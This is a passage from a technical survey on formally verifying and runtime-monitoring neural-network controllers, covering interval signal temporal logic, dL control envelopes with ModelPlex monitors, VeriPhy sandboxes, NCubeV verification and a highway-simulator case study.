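- The minimum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [min(a, c), min(b, d)].
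- The maximum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [max(a, c), max(b, d)].

In *interval STL*, a signal has one interval for each state variable at each time step, and a formula's margin is also an interval. The verdict is "true" if the margin interval contains no negative numbers, "false" if it contains only negative numbers, and "undefined" otherwise.

By the soundness theorem, if a run lies inside the interval signal at every time step, its ordinary margin lies inside the computed margin interval. A "true" verdict therefore means that every run inside the signal satisfies the formula, and a "false" verdict means that every such run violates it.

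The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. For a single comparison, the claim is the definition of an inclusion function for h. Suppose the claim holds for two formulas φ and ψ, so that a run's margins r and s lie in [a, b] and [c, d]. Then min(r, s) is at least min(a, c) and at most min(b, d), which proves the claim for "φ and ψ". The argument for "or" is the same with maximums. For "not φ", the margin changes sign, so its interval becomes [−b, −a]. "Always", "eventually" and "until" combine minimums and maximums over several time steps, so repeating these arguments proves the claim for every formula.

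The theorem allows uncertainty in the formula as well as in the signal. If an engineer knows only that a limit lies between 0.68 and 0.72, the program can use that interval in place of the limit.

Baird and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as "true". That is correct for p ≥ 0, but "not (p ≥ 0)" also has a margin of zero at p = 0, so both would count as true. Formulas with negations therefore need a stricter rule at zero.

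The margin interval is minimal if the formula has no negations, every h has a minimal inclusion function, and no h decreases when a state variable increases. The lowest and highest signals then give the lowest and highest margins. The formula "always p ≥ 0" meets these conditions, but a band such as 0.5 ≤ p ≤ 1 does not, because its upper bound uses h = 1 − p, which decreases as p increases.

Baird and colleagues tried the method on a recorded flight of a miniature blimp. The blimp had to stay out of a square region or, failing that, leave within three seconds and stay out for two. It also had to slow to 2 metres per second or less within three seconds. They allowed for errors of 2 centimetres in each position coordinate and 7.5 centimetres per second in each velocity coordinate. Interval monitoring took 7.3 milliseconds per time step and ordinary monitoring took 3.5, roughly as one would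 expect, since interval monitoring computes both ends of an interval instead of one number.

They also used interval STL to choose actions for a simple simulated system with small disturbances. At each step, an optimiser picked the smallest action that kept the lower end of the margin interval at or above zero. This took 0.46 seconds per step, compared with 0.15 for a version without uncertainty. Since the steps were 0.25 seconds apart, the interval version was too slow for live control on the computer they used. In a test with no uncertainty in the formula, the margin intervals were as narrow as possible at 107 of 119 steps and at most 10% too wide at 116.

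Neither system had a neural network, and the uncertainty was small in both. A verifier has to handle much larger sets.

### The vehicle's program on three inputs

The table shows the vehicle's program with plain intervals for the property always[0,1] p ≥ 0.

| Input | Speed | Next distance | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the point 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | true |
| a reading of 3 with an error of up to 0.1 | [1.175, 1.325] | [1.575, 1.925] | [1.575, 1.925] | true |
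| the set [1, 3] | [0.25, 1.5] | [−0.5, 2.75] | [−0.5, 2.75] | undefined |

The program treats a single value such as 3 as the interval [3, 3]. If the inclusion functions are exact on single points, as minimal ones are, each operation then returns an interval whose two ends are equal. In exact arithmetic, the interval program therefore gives the same margin as an ordinary monitor on any fully observed run. Soundness alone does not guarantee this, because a function that always returns the interval of all real numbers is also sound.

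For the reading with an error, the true distance lies in [2.9, 3.1]. The exact range of the closed loop g on that interval is [1.675, 1.825], which is narrower than the computed interval [1.575, 1.925] but can miss the true next distance. The network receives the reading 3 and sets a speed of 1.25, whatever the true distance is. If the true distance is 2.9, the next one is 1.65, which is outside the exact range of g. Plain intervals include this case because they allow any speed in the range to go with any distance in the range. This made them fail as a verifier in the second section, but here the speed and the true distance can vary separately. A program that uses linear bounds would have to represent the reading and the true distance as different variables.

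Plain intervals fail for the set [1, 3], as they did in the second section, but the same margin rules return "true" with linear bounds on the next distance. The engineer can therefore change the abstract domain without rewriting the formula or the controller.

The same scheme can handle unfinished runs. The rules of Deshmukh and colleagues amount to interval STL in which each past reading is a single point and each future reading is [−∞, ∞]. The program can instead compute the future distances by running the network and the plant model forward from the last reading. After the readings 3 and 1.75, it predicts 0.875 and 0.4375, so the verdict on always[0,3] p ≥ 0 is already "true", provided that the vehicle moves as the model predicts.

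Monitoring and verification already overlapped in earlier work. Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn (2016), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis*, simulate a continuous system with intervals that provably contain the solution, find the periods in which each comparison in the formula holds, and combine these periods according to the formula. They call this monitoring, but the program checks a model rather than a running system. It returns true, false or, if the chosen precision is too low, inconclusive. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) also uses three truth values.

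### One method for verification and monitoring

*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) uses interval STL to evaluate both sets of states and single runs, with reachable sets estimated from sample runs. It fits an ellipsoid around the sampled states at each time step, and uses further runs to bound the probability that a new run leaves the ellipsoids at any step. For each comparison in the formula, an optimiser finds the smallest and largest values of h on the ellipsoid. The interval rules combine these bounds into an interval for the whole formula.

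The soundness theorem guarantees that if a run stays inside the ellipsoids, its margin for the formula is inside the computed interval. The margin is therefore at least as likely to be in the interval as the run is to stay in the ellipsoids.

The verification example is a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller. Over five seconds, the quadrotor had to stay below 1.5 metres, stay above 0.85 metres after the first second, and avoid moving fast and rotating fast at the same time. The margin interval was [0.035, 0.131], so the verdict was "true". The probability that a run falls outside the sets was at most 9.1%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

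Using sets weakened the guarantee, since estimating the margin directly from the sample runs gave a narrower interval and a failure bound of only 2.2%. But the sets can be reused for a different formula without new runs, and evaluating the formula on them took 0.4 seconds instead of 6.6. The 9.1% failure bound is probably very pessimistic, since the margins of 150,000 further runs all fell inside the interval.

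For the monitoring example, Krasowski and colleagues simulated two vessels approaching each other head-on. They computed the other vessel's reachable sets in advance, and the monitor shifted and rotated them to match its current position and heading. Looking 2.5 seconds ahead took 82 milliseconds on average. The formula describes a dangerous encounter, so "true" means the vessel must take evasive action. The designer has to decide what the vessel does when the verdict is "undefined". A vessel that also evades in that case reacts to every danger the sets cover but may turn unnecessarily, while one that waits for "true" avoids unnecessary turns but may react late.

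This is the clearest evidence that one evaluation method can handle both sets of states and single runs, although neither example has a neural network controller. The guarantee assumes that initial states and disturbances have the same distribution in operation as in the samples. Krasowski and colleagues note that reachable sets computed from a model would make the result certain instead of probable, if the model is correct.

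### Why exact sets can still give "undefined"

A property can hold on every run and still get the verdict "undefined", even if the reachable sets are exact. Suppose the vehicle must be between 0.5 and 1 metre from the wall at step 1 or step 2. In STL this is eventually[1,2] (0.5 ≤ p ≤ 1).

Every run from [1, 3] has this property. If a run starts between 1 and 2 metres, its distance at step 1 is between 0.5 and 1 metres. If it starts between 2 and 3 metres, its distance is between 1 and 1.75 metres at step 1, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.875 metres at step 2.

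Interval STL works with the exact sets [0.5, 1.75] and [0.25, 0.875]. The margin of the band is the smaller of p − 0.5 and 1 − p.

| Step | Distance | p − 0.5 | 1 − p | Margin of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 1.75] | [0, 1.25] | [−0.75, 0.5] | [−0.75, 0.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.875] | [−0.25, 0.375] | [0.125, 0.75] | [−0.25, 0.375] |

The maximum over the two steps is [−0.25, 0.5], so the verdict is "undefined". The margins of the real runs lie between 0 and 0.25.

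The lower end, −0.25, comes from a distance of 1.75 at step 1 followed by 0.25 at step 2. The vehicle reaches 1.75 only from a start at 3 metres and 0.25 only from a start at 1 metre, so no run contains both. But the intervals do not record which distances belong to the same run. The soundness theorem covers every signal that fits inside the intervals, including this impossible one, which violates the property. Computing the sets more accurately cannot help, because they are already exact.

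A requirement like "always p ≥ 0" can be checked one step at a time, because all runs satisfy it exactly when the whole set of states satisfies p ≥ 0 at each step. But with "eventually", different runs can succeed at different steps, so there may be no step at which the whole set succeeds. Similarly, with "or", different runs can satisfy different alternatives, so there may be no alternative that the whole set satisfies.

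### Tracking which starting states satisfy each part

Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, solve this problem by recording which starting states may fail each part of the formula. They work with linear systems, whose equations only add state variables and inputs multiplied by constants. Their verifier proceeds as follows:

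1. Compute the reachable sets as zonotopes. Shared noise variables stand for the starting state and for the uncertain input in each time step.
2. For each comparison and each time, find the values of the noise variables for which the comparison may fail.
3. For "or" and "eventually", keep only the values for which every alternative may fail. For "and" and "always", collect the values for which any part may fail.
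4. If no values remain, the property holds. Otherwise, search for a starting state and inputs that certainly violate it. If there are none, halve the time step and start again.

The vehicle's starting distance is p = 2 + ε₁, with ε₁ between −1 and 1. The band fails at step 1 only if ε₁ > 0, and at step 2 only if ε₁ < 0. No value of ε₁ meets both conditions, so the property holds.

A start at exactly 2 metres leads to distances of 1 and 0.5, the two edges of the band, so the margin is zero. Even a small approximation error would make the two failing ranges overlap around ε₁ = 0, and the proof would fail. If the band ran from 0.4 to 1.1 metres, the proof could succeed despite some error, but checking the whole sets would still give "undefined". Kochdumper and Bak prove that their method always finishes with the correct answer, except in borderline cases like the one with zero margin.

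Splitting the starting set at 2 metres would also work here. But if the inputs are uncertain, a verifier may also need to split the input range at every time step, which quickly increases the number of pieces. Tracking finds the dividing lines directly from the sets.

In one example, a mobile robot must visit one region within four seconds, be in another exactly six seconds after that visit, and avoid an obstacle throughout. The first region never contains the robot's whole reachable set, so an earlier method that checks whole sets can't prove the property, however accurate the sets are. With tracking, the proof took 2.9 seconds. In a heat-flow problem with 1,000 state variables, a temperature had to either stay above a limit from 3 to 4 seconds or fall below it at some time from 4 to 6 seconds. The set as a whole met neither requirement, but every starting state that failed one met the other.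 The method solved all 12 problems in this group, six with true properties and six with false ones, in under a minute each.

A closed loop with a neural network is nonlinear. Taylor models and zonotopes can still express later states in terms of the starting state, so the necessary information is available. But Kochdumper and Bak expect the regions of possible failure in nonlinear systems to have curved boundaries, which makes it harder to check whether any values remain.

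A verdict can also be "undefined" for the simpler reason that the sets are too loose or that the simulation ended before the formula's time window. In *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025) attach to each undefined result a list of the reachable sets that caused it, with a marker for missing time. Their program then recomputes only the listed sets, over shorter time intervals, or extends the simulation.

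In a test on a nonlinear oscillator, the verdict was at first undefined for 4.5 of the first 7 seconds, and refinement reduced this to half a second. For one moment that needed high precision, the program took 0.7 seconds to reach a definite verdict, compared with 3.5 seconds when it used small steps throughout.

This kind of refinement would not help with the vehicle's "eventually" property, because it tightens the sets without recording which distances belong to the same run. A general verifier needs both techniques.

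### TorchLean: one graph with several kinds of arithmetic

Even if an engineer writes a network only once, the verifier and the vehicle often use converted copies. Engineers usually export the network from the training software to an exchange format and then load it into the verifier. Each conversion can change what the network computes, for example by adding a bias along the wrong axis of an array. The verifier may then prove a property of a different function from the one the vehicle runs.

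*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The framework represents a network as a graph of elementary operations, each with a precise meaning. The same graph can then run on real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, intervals, or the linear (affine) bounds that CROWN uses.

The soundness proof goes through the graph one operation at a time, with the same composition argument as for interval STL, but here Lean checks it. How much Lean has checked differs from part to part:

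| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | defined in Lean |
| Interval and affine bounds | proved for a selected set of operations |
| Translation of a written model into the graph | proved for a restricted class of programs |
| 32-bit arithmetic | modelled bit by bit in Lean; proved to equal the exact result of each core operation, rounded, if no overflow or invalid value occurs |
| Results from outside verifiers | not trusted until Lean has checked them |
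| Real processors and GPU code | assumed to match the model |

The last row matters most for a deployed controller. A Lean theorem about the graph applies to the program in the vehicle only if the processor does the same arithmetic as the model. George and colleagues do not prove that it does, so this must be shown separately for each target.

The experiments also show how much precision and speed are currently lost as a result. On 30 verification problems for a network that recognises handwritten digits, interval bounds in Lean proved none and affine bounds proved six. An outside program that optimises the bounds proved 13, but these count as TorchLean results only once Lean has checked the exported bounds. The six proofs still rely on trusting some arithmetic, because that test used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, whose operations Lean's proof checker cannot verify.

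Arithmetic that Lean can reason about is far slower than standard arithmetic. One stage of refining a neural network controller took 0.015 seconds with the standard software and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's bit-by-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. This is too slow for run-time monitoring, but it could still be useful for checking a small network before deployment.

### Keeping both guarantees

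The shared program is a sound verifier only if every operation has a sound set version, and testing the program on single runs does not check this. The faulty GELU rule in the second section, which takes its bounds from the two ends of the input range, is exact on single points. A monitor using that rule would therefore work correctly, even though a verifier using the same code could report false properties as proven.

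Branches in the code can cause the same problem. The vehicle's controller could also take this form: if p ≤ 2 then v = 0.5·p, otherwise v = 0.25·p + 0.5. The condition holds for some values in the interval [1, 3] but not for others. A program that compared only the upper end with 2 would take the second branch and compute speeds of [0.75, 1.25], which leaves out the true speed of 0.5 at 1 metre. A sound program has to follow both branches and combine the results.

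The sets must also contain the real run, so a proof for starts in [1, 3] does not cover a start at 3.2 metres. Interval STL, as Baird and colleagues define it, covers only the sampled time steps. To cover the time between them, the program needs sets for whole time intervals, such as the tubes from the third section. Krasowski and colleagues know of no method that computes such sets from samples alone with a comparable guarantee.

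Finally, the theorem about interval STL assumes exact real numbers, but a computer rounds. If it rounds the upper end of an interval down, the interval may no longer contain the true value. The standard remedy is to round lower ends down and upper ends up. George and colleagues prove in Lean that their 32-bit intervals contain the exact results of individual operations. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave rounding errors to a later version of npinterval, the package used in both demonstrations by Baird and colleagues. Rounding in the deployed network can also take its output outside the computed bounds.

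With outward rounding, a single point can become a very narrow interval, so the shared program's answer can differ from an ordinary monitor's. If the margin is within rounding error of zero, the shared program returns "undefined", while an ordinary monitor returns a definite verdict that may be wrong.

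## Can one proved condition serve as both the verification target and the monitor?

For the vehicle, the condition p − v ≥ 0 can serve as both the verification target and the monitor. It means the speed the network has chosen cannot carry the vehicle past the wall before the next decision. A monitor can check this for each decision during operation, and a verifier can prove it in advance for every decision the network could make. In both cases, safety follows from the same proof, which is about the plant and does not involve a neural network.

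### A rule for choosing actions

A *control envelope* specifies which actions are allowed in each state. The vehicle's envelope allows any speed v with p − v ≥ 0. At 3 metres, it allows any speed up to 3 metres per second, although the network would choose 1.25. Infinitely many controllers therefore satisfy the envelope, and a proof that it is safe covers them all.

*Differential dynamic logic* (dL) is a language for stating and proving such claims. It describes the controller and the plant as short programs, which may contain free choices and differential equations:

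- ctrl: v := ∗; ?(p − v ≥ 0); t := 0
- plant: p′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1

The controller picks any speed, discards it if it fails the test after the question mark, and sets a timer to zero. The distance then falls at the rate v for at most one second. The safety claim is

p ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)∗] p ≥ 0.

The star means that the loop repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The proof is by induction. Suppose p ≥ 0 and the controller picks an allowed speed v. After s seconds, with s between 0 and 1, the distance is p − s·v. If v is positive, this is at least p − v, and the envelope ensures that p − v ≥ 0. If v is zero or negative, the vehicle stands still or backs away. In both cases the next decision starts from p ≥ 0, so the proof covers any number of steps, with no time limit. It also holds if the controller sometimes acts early.

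*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the method with almost the same example. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL.

### From the rule to a formula

A program with free choices is no use as a monitor, because a monitor has to judge the one decision the network made. *ModelPlex*, the method of Mitsch and Platzer, turns the envelope into a formula about the values before and after a decision. A plus sign marks the values after it. For the vehicle, the formula is

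p⁺ = p and p − v⁺ ≥ 0 and t⁺ = 0.

ModelPlex starts with the condition that the envelope's program has at least one run from the old values to the new ones. The theorem prover then removes the program one instruction at a time. A free choice of v can end in v⁺ only if the program chose v⁺, so v⁺ replaces v in the test. No instruction changes p, so p⁺ must equal p, and the last instruction sets the timer to zero. The result is an arithmetic formula that a monitor can evaluate by inserting numbers. Because every step is a proof step, the envelope is guaranteed to allow any decision that satisfies the formula.

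Mitsch and Platzer point out that monitoring the safety property itself, or the invariant from the proof, catches a fault too late, because by the time either one fails, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the vehicle is at 0.5 metres and a faulty network chooses a speed of 0.6. The safety property and the invariant are both p ≥ 0, which is still true. The formula gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the monitor can reject the speed before the vehicle moves.

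### Why both uses inherit the same proof

The induction needs only one fact about the controller, which is that it picks an allowed action whenever p ≥ 0.

A monitor establishes this fact one decision at a time. At 3 metres it computes 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 and accepts the decision. If a decision fails the check, a fallback controller must supply another action, one that the envelope allows in every state of the invariant. Stopping is such an action, because p − 0 ≥ 0 whenever p ≥ 0.

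A verifier establishes the fact for all decisions at once by proving

p − N(p) ≥ 0 for every p ≥ 0.

This is true because N(p) is at most p/2. The verifier only has to analyse a single pass through the network. After retraining, it has to repeat this analysis but not the proof about the plant.

Verification reveals more about the network than monitoring does. The fourth section described a second network that agrees with N except near 1.8 metres, where it sets a speed of 5. A monitor would accept every decision this network makes on the run from 3 metres, but a verifier would reject the network.

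A failed check does not show that the network is unsafe, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary. For a robot in a corridor, *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses an envelope that allows driving only if the robot could travel at its maximum speed until the next decision without hitting anything. The vehicle's maximum speed from the starting distances considered here is 1.25, so this rule would stop it at any distance below 1.25 metres. The network's speed of 0.5 at 1 metre is safe but would fail the check. A monitor would then stop the vehicle unnecessarily, and a verifier could not prove that the network obeys the rule. It is therefore better to prove the most permissive envelope possible.

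### Monitoring decisions and monitoring the plant

So far the formula checks only the decision. The induction also assumes that the vehicle then moves as the plant model predicts, and ModelPlex can derive monitors for this too. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish three kinds:

| Monitor | When it checks | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | before the action takes effect | Does the envelope allow this action? |
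| Model monitor | after the next sensor reading | Can the model explain what happened? |
| Prediction monitor | before the action takes effect | Is the action still safe if the plant deviates by a limited amount? |

For instance, if the vehicle might move up to 10% faster than commanded, the prediction monitor would check p − 1.1·v ≥ 0. The vehicle's network also passes this check.

A model monitor that required exact agreement would raise constant alarms, because real sensor readings always deviate a little from the model. Bohrer and colleagues use a looser check, which they call a plant monitor, that requires the remaining distance to be enough for the rest of the control period. Suppose the vehicle sets off from 1.75 metres at 0.875 metres per second. After half a second, the model predicts a distance of 1.3125 metres, and the vehicle may travel another 0.4375 metres before the next decision.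 The plant monitor accepts a reading of 0.6 metres, although the model is clearly wrong, but raises an alarm at 0.3 metres.

The fallback is provably safe when the controller monitor rejects a decision. A plant alarm means the real system has departed from the model, so the proof no longer covers even the fallback, and braking is only a best effort. Proving the network's decisions safe in advance can replace the controller monitor, but not the plant monitor, because that proof relies on the same plant model.

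### Overriding or filtering the network's actions

*VeriPhy*, the system that Bohrer and colleagues built, places an untrusted controller inside a verified program, the *sandbox*. In each control cycle, the sandbox does the following:

1. Run the untrusted controller and evaluate the controller monitor on its decision.
2. Send the decision to the motors if the monitor returns "true". Otherwise send the fallback action.
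3. Read the sensors and evaluate the plant monitor. If it does not return "true", leave the loop and report a violation.

Bohrer and colleagues prove that every run of the sandbox is safe if it starts in a permitted state and the two monitors and the fallback are correct. They also extend the guarantee to the machine code. The monitors compute with intervals of 32-bit integers, so a verdict can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and the sandbox uses the fallback for both "false" and "unknown". A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that definite verdicts agree with exact arithmetic, and a verified compiler produces the executable. The guarantee holds only if, among other things, the sensors are accurate and the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory.

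Always switching to the fallback can be wasteful, because many networks rank several actions and a lower-ranked one may be safe. *Justified speculative control*, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018, uses the formula as a filter and takes the highest-ranked action that passes. Suppose that at 0.7 metres a network ranks a speed of 1 first, 0.5 second and 0 last. VeriPhy would reject the first choice and stop the vehicle, while the filter would select 0.5. Developers can also use the filter during training, so that the network learns without taking unsafe actions. The method normally applies the filter only while the plant behaves as the model predicts.

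### Proving the network's decisions in advance

*VerSAILLE*, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) present in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, uses the formula as a verification target. Suppose that dL has a proof of

start → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe

with invariant I, and that M is the ModelPlex formula. The theorem states that if a sound verifier finds no input x for which I(x) is true and M(x, g(x)) is false, then

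start → [(g; plant)∗] safe

also holds, with the network g in place of the envelope.

Since dL has no instruction for running a neural network, the proof represents the network g by a program that picks arbitrary outputs and keeps them only if they equal the network's outputs. The verifier's result implies that the envelope allows everything this program does from a state in the invariant, so the induction for the envelope also applies to the network. The theorem also lets developers restrict the inputs to the range used in training, but the guarantee then covers only runs that stay within that range.

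Most network verifiers can handle p − N(p) ≥ 0. More realistic formulas contain squares, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, and complicated combinations of "and" and "or". Most verifiers accept neither, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool, originally N³V and now NCubeV, which works as follows:

1. Add piecewise linear bounds for each nonlinear expression.
2. Divide the inputs into regions and pass a purely linear problem for each region to an existing verifier.
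3. If that verifier reports a possible violation, find the surrounding set of inputs on which every ReLU stays in the same linear piece. The network is a linear function there, so an SMT solver can check the original formula with only as many unknowns as the network has inputs.

The third step removes the false alarms that the linear bounds cause. In exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, although its worst-case running time is still exponential. NCubeV can also list every region of inputs where the network breaks the rule.

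In a cruise-control experiment, a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting some training runs in the unsafe regions that NCubeV had found. After two rounds, NCubeV proved in 124 seconds that the network was safe for trips of any length, except in a small region very close to the car in front. A braking fallback has to cover that region, so the final design still combines a proof with a monitor.

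Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of the same state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown". The comparison somewhat favours VerSAILLE, which started with a proved envelope and invariant, while the other tools had to analyse the plant themselves. Those tools were also the ones from the 2022 competition. Still, the comparison shows how much easier the problem becomes once someone has proved an envelope.

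The largest test concerned networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. Each network handles one previous piece of advice and has six layers of 45 neurons. For intruders in level flight, NCubeV proved two of the eight networks safe, each in about 20 minutes. One of these proofs needed the exact check in the third step, because linear bounds alone gave false counterexamples. The other six networks were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, a network reversed earlier advice to climb, and a near collision followed six seconds later. For intruders that climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples to the two networks proved safe for level flight.

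### The highway study

Prebet and colleagues tried all three uses on one problem, a car on a single-lane highway. The specification and the simulator, highway-env, came from a public case-study challenge.

In the model, the other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The controlled car acts at least once every T seconds and can always achieve some minimum braking force. If the controlled car is behind, the envelope compares where the two cars would stop in the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as possible and the controlled car brakes with only its minimum force. If the controlled car does not brake immediately, the envelope also accounts for the distance the car travels before its next decision and any change in its speed during that time.

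For example, suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, and T is one second. Each car needs 40 metres to stop. If the controlled car keeps its speed for a second before braking, it needs 60 metres, so the gap must be more than 20 metres. If it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for that second, it covers 22.5 metres and then needs another 62.5 metres to stop, so the gap must be more than 45 metres.

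Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that this envelope prevents collisions for trips of any length, whether the controlled car is behind or ahead. They evaluated networks only with the controlled car behind. Each network scores three actions, which are braking, keeping the same speed and accelerating. Braking always satisfies the ModelPlex formula, and the other two actions satisfy it only if the gap is large enough.

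The first difficulty was that the simulator's actions did not match the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, as configured for the supplied networks, it lowered a target speed by 5, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when told to brake. The proof did not apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained new networks.

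The first of these networks had two layers of 256 ReLUs and did not crash in 1,000 simulated runs. NCubeV nevertheless found 14,917 input regions where the network broke the rule. Breaking the rule does not always lead to a crash, so Prebet and colleagues simulated runs from these regions and found 538 crashes. Braking would have prevented every one. When the car in front made an emergency stop, they found 3,593 crashes.

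The network had not learned to brake in time because the simulator seldom required it. The simulated cars followed a model designed for studying traffic jams and rarely braked hard. The simulator also always gave the controlled car full braking force and appeared to start runs from only a small part of the possible states.

Prebet and colleagues then added the monitor with a fallback and, separately, the filter to the same network. They ran 1,000 simulations per setting, all from states in the invariant. Prebet and colleagues report these average rewards and crash rates:

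| Car in front | Network alone | Monitor with fallback | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal simulator behaviour | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Emergency braking | 5.44, 99.6% crashes | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

The monitor reduced the reward by about 5% in normal traffic, while the filter did not reduce it, probably because the filter can keep the car's speed steady where the monitor would brake. The filter did this in 6.3% of time steps, and the monitor never did. Both prevented all crashes during emergency braking, where the network alone almost always crashed.

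The monitor was a Python program without VeriPhy's guarantees for machine code. Prebet and colleagues also had to relax the filter's check of the plant, because the simulator departed from the model so often that the original check would have switched the filter off in most states. The proof covers only a simulator that behaves like the model, so the absence of crashes is experimental evidence rather than a proved result.

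For the second network, they changed the training. Most runs now started in the invariant, and in each control cycle there was a 15% chance that a car would begin an emergency stop. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency braking, but it was still unsafe:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
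| Cars in the verified scenario | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions where the network breaks the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found, normal simulator behaviour | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, emergency braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crash counts show that a network can complete 1,000 ordinary simulations without crashing and still crash from deliberately chosen starting states. The second network's larger counts do not show that it is worse, because the scenarios differ and the starting states were not a random sample.

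In 181 of the runs with normal traffic and 40 of those with emergency braking, the car crashed even if it braked as hard as it could from the start. According to the proof, this should be impossible. It happened because the simulator computed motion in short steps and treated speed as constant within each one. With ten steps per second, a car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops after 41 metres instead of 40. These crashes disappeared when Prebet and colleagues used shorter steps, but almost all of the crashes under the network's control remained.

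Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current highway-env simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. Where the model and the simulator disagreed, they treated the model as correct, which they could justify because the challenge had a written specification. Without one, a developer would have to find out whether the model or the simulator is closer to the real car before relying on either the proof or the tests.

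## Can the verifier run on board, and does its alarm come in time?

Verification before deployment has to cover every state in the starting set. A verifier on board only has to cover the states the vehicle can reach in a short time from its current one, and it can then start again from the next sensor reading. It also doesn't need a proved control envelope, which somebody has to derive for each plant. But it has to finish each analysis before the result is out of date.

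### Checking a certificate near the current state

Henzinger and colleagues designed a monitor of this kind for barrier functions, whose sign separates safe from unsafe states. The barrier function is B here, because h stands for a length of time. Training often produces a B that nobody has managed to verify over the whole state space, so the monitor verifies it only where the system is heading:

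1. Read the current state.
2. Compute an over-approximation of the states that the system can enter within the look-ahead time.
3. Check the conditions on B for every state in that region.
4. If the check fails, warn, and keep the warning on for the rest of the run.

A single check is sound because the run stays inside the region and the conditions hold everywhere in it, including along the run.

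Henzinger and colleagues assume a verifier that returns "valid" if and only if the conditions hold throughout the region. The proof uses only the fact that the conditions hold whenever the verifier returns "valid", so a sound but incomplete verifier, such as one based on linear bounds, is enough. A verifier that is also complete would reduce the number of false alarms but couldn't remove them all, because the conditions may fail at a state in the region that the run never reaches.

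### How far ahead the monitor must look

The system keeps moving while the verifier computes. Suppose the monitor reads the state every ε seconds, and each positive verdict should cover the next h seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound for positive verdicts if every check looks 2ε + h seconds ahead and takes less than ε seconds.

With ε = 0.2 and h = 1, each check has to cover 1.4 seconds and finish in less than 0.2 seconds:

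- At 3.0 seconds the monitor reads the state and starts a check that covers the time up to 4.4 seconds.
- By 3.2 seconds it has the result. It reads the state again and starts the next check.
- By 3.4 seconds the next result replaces the first one.

The monitor may have to rely on the first result until 3.4 seconds, so that result must cover the time up to 4.4 seconds to guarantee one second ahead. If each check covered only 1.2 seconds, just 0.8 seconds of the guarantee would remain when the next result arrived. No result exists when the vehicle sets off, so someone has to verify the first ε + h = 1.2 seconds in advance.

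If a check takes longer than ε, the monitor can run several at once. Suppose each check takes 0.5 seconds, a new one still starts every 0.2 seconds, and h is 1 second. The result for the reading at 3.0 seconds arrives at 3.5 and the next result at 3.7, so the first has to cover the time up to 4.7 seconds. The look-ahead is the computation time plus ε plus h, or 1.7 seconds, and up to three checks run at the same time. A longer look-ahead makes the region larger, which slows each check, so extra processors can't compensate for an arbitrarily slow verifier.

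### Why checking near one run is cheaper

The first section's comparison of a trillion grid points with a hundred assumes that the quantity in a condition changes by at most L per unit of distance in the state space. Grid points c/L apart are then enough to check the condition to within c. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs about (L/c)ᵈ points, while a run of length 1 needs about L/c. With L = 10 and c = 0.1, the cube needs about 100ᵈ points and the run about 100.

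This comparison is too favourable to the monitor, because nobody knows the run in advance. The monitor has to check a region with as many dimensions as the state space, and it saves work only because the region is small. With six state variables, a region one tenth as wide as the state space in every direction has a millionth of its volume. Doubling the region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 64, so looking further ahead can quickly eliminate the saving.

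### The satellite experiment

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that must stay within a safe region as it approaches another satellite. The state has three variables for relative position and three for relative velocity, and B is a ReLU network.

In each piece of the state space where the same ReLUs are active, the conditions on B are linear inequalities. The monitor first grows the region of possible states step by step. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check ends. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a piece containing points where B = 0, since a run has to cross this boundary to become unsafe. It checks the conditions there and then in neighbouring pieces, which differ by one active ReLU.

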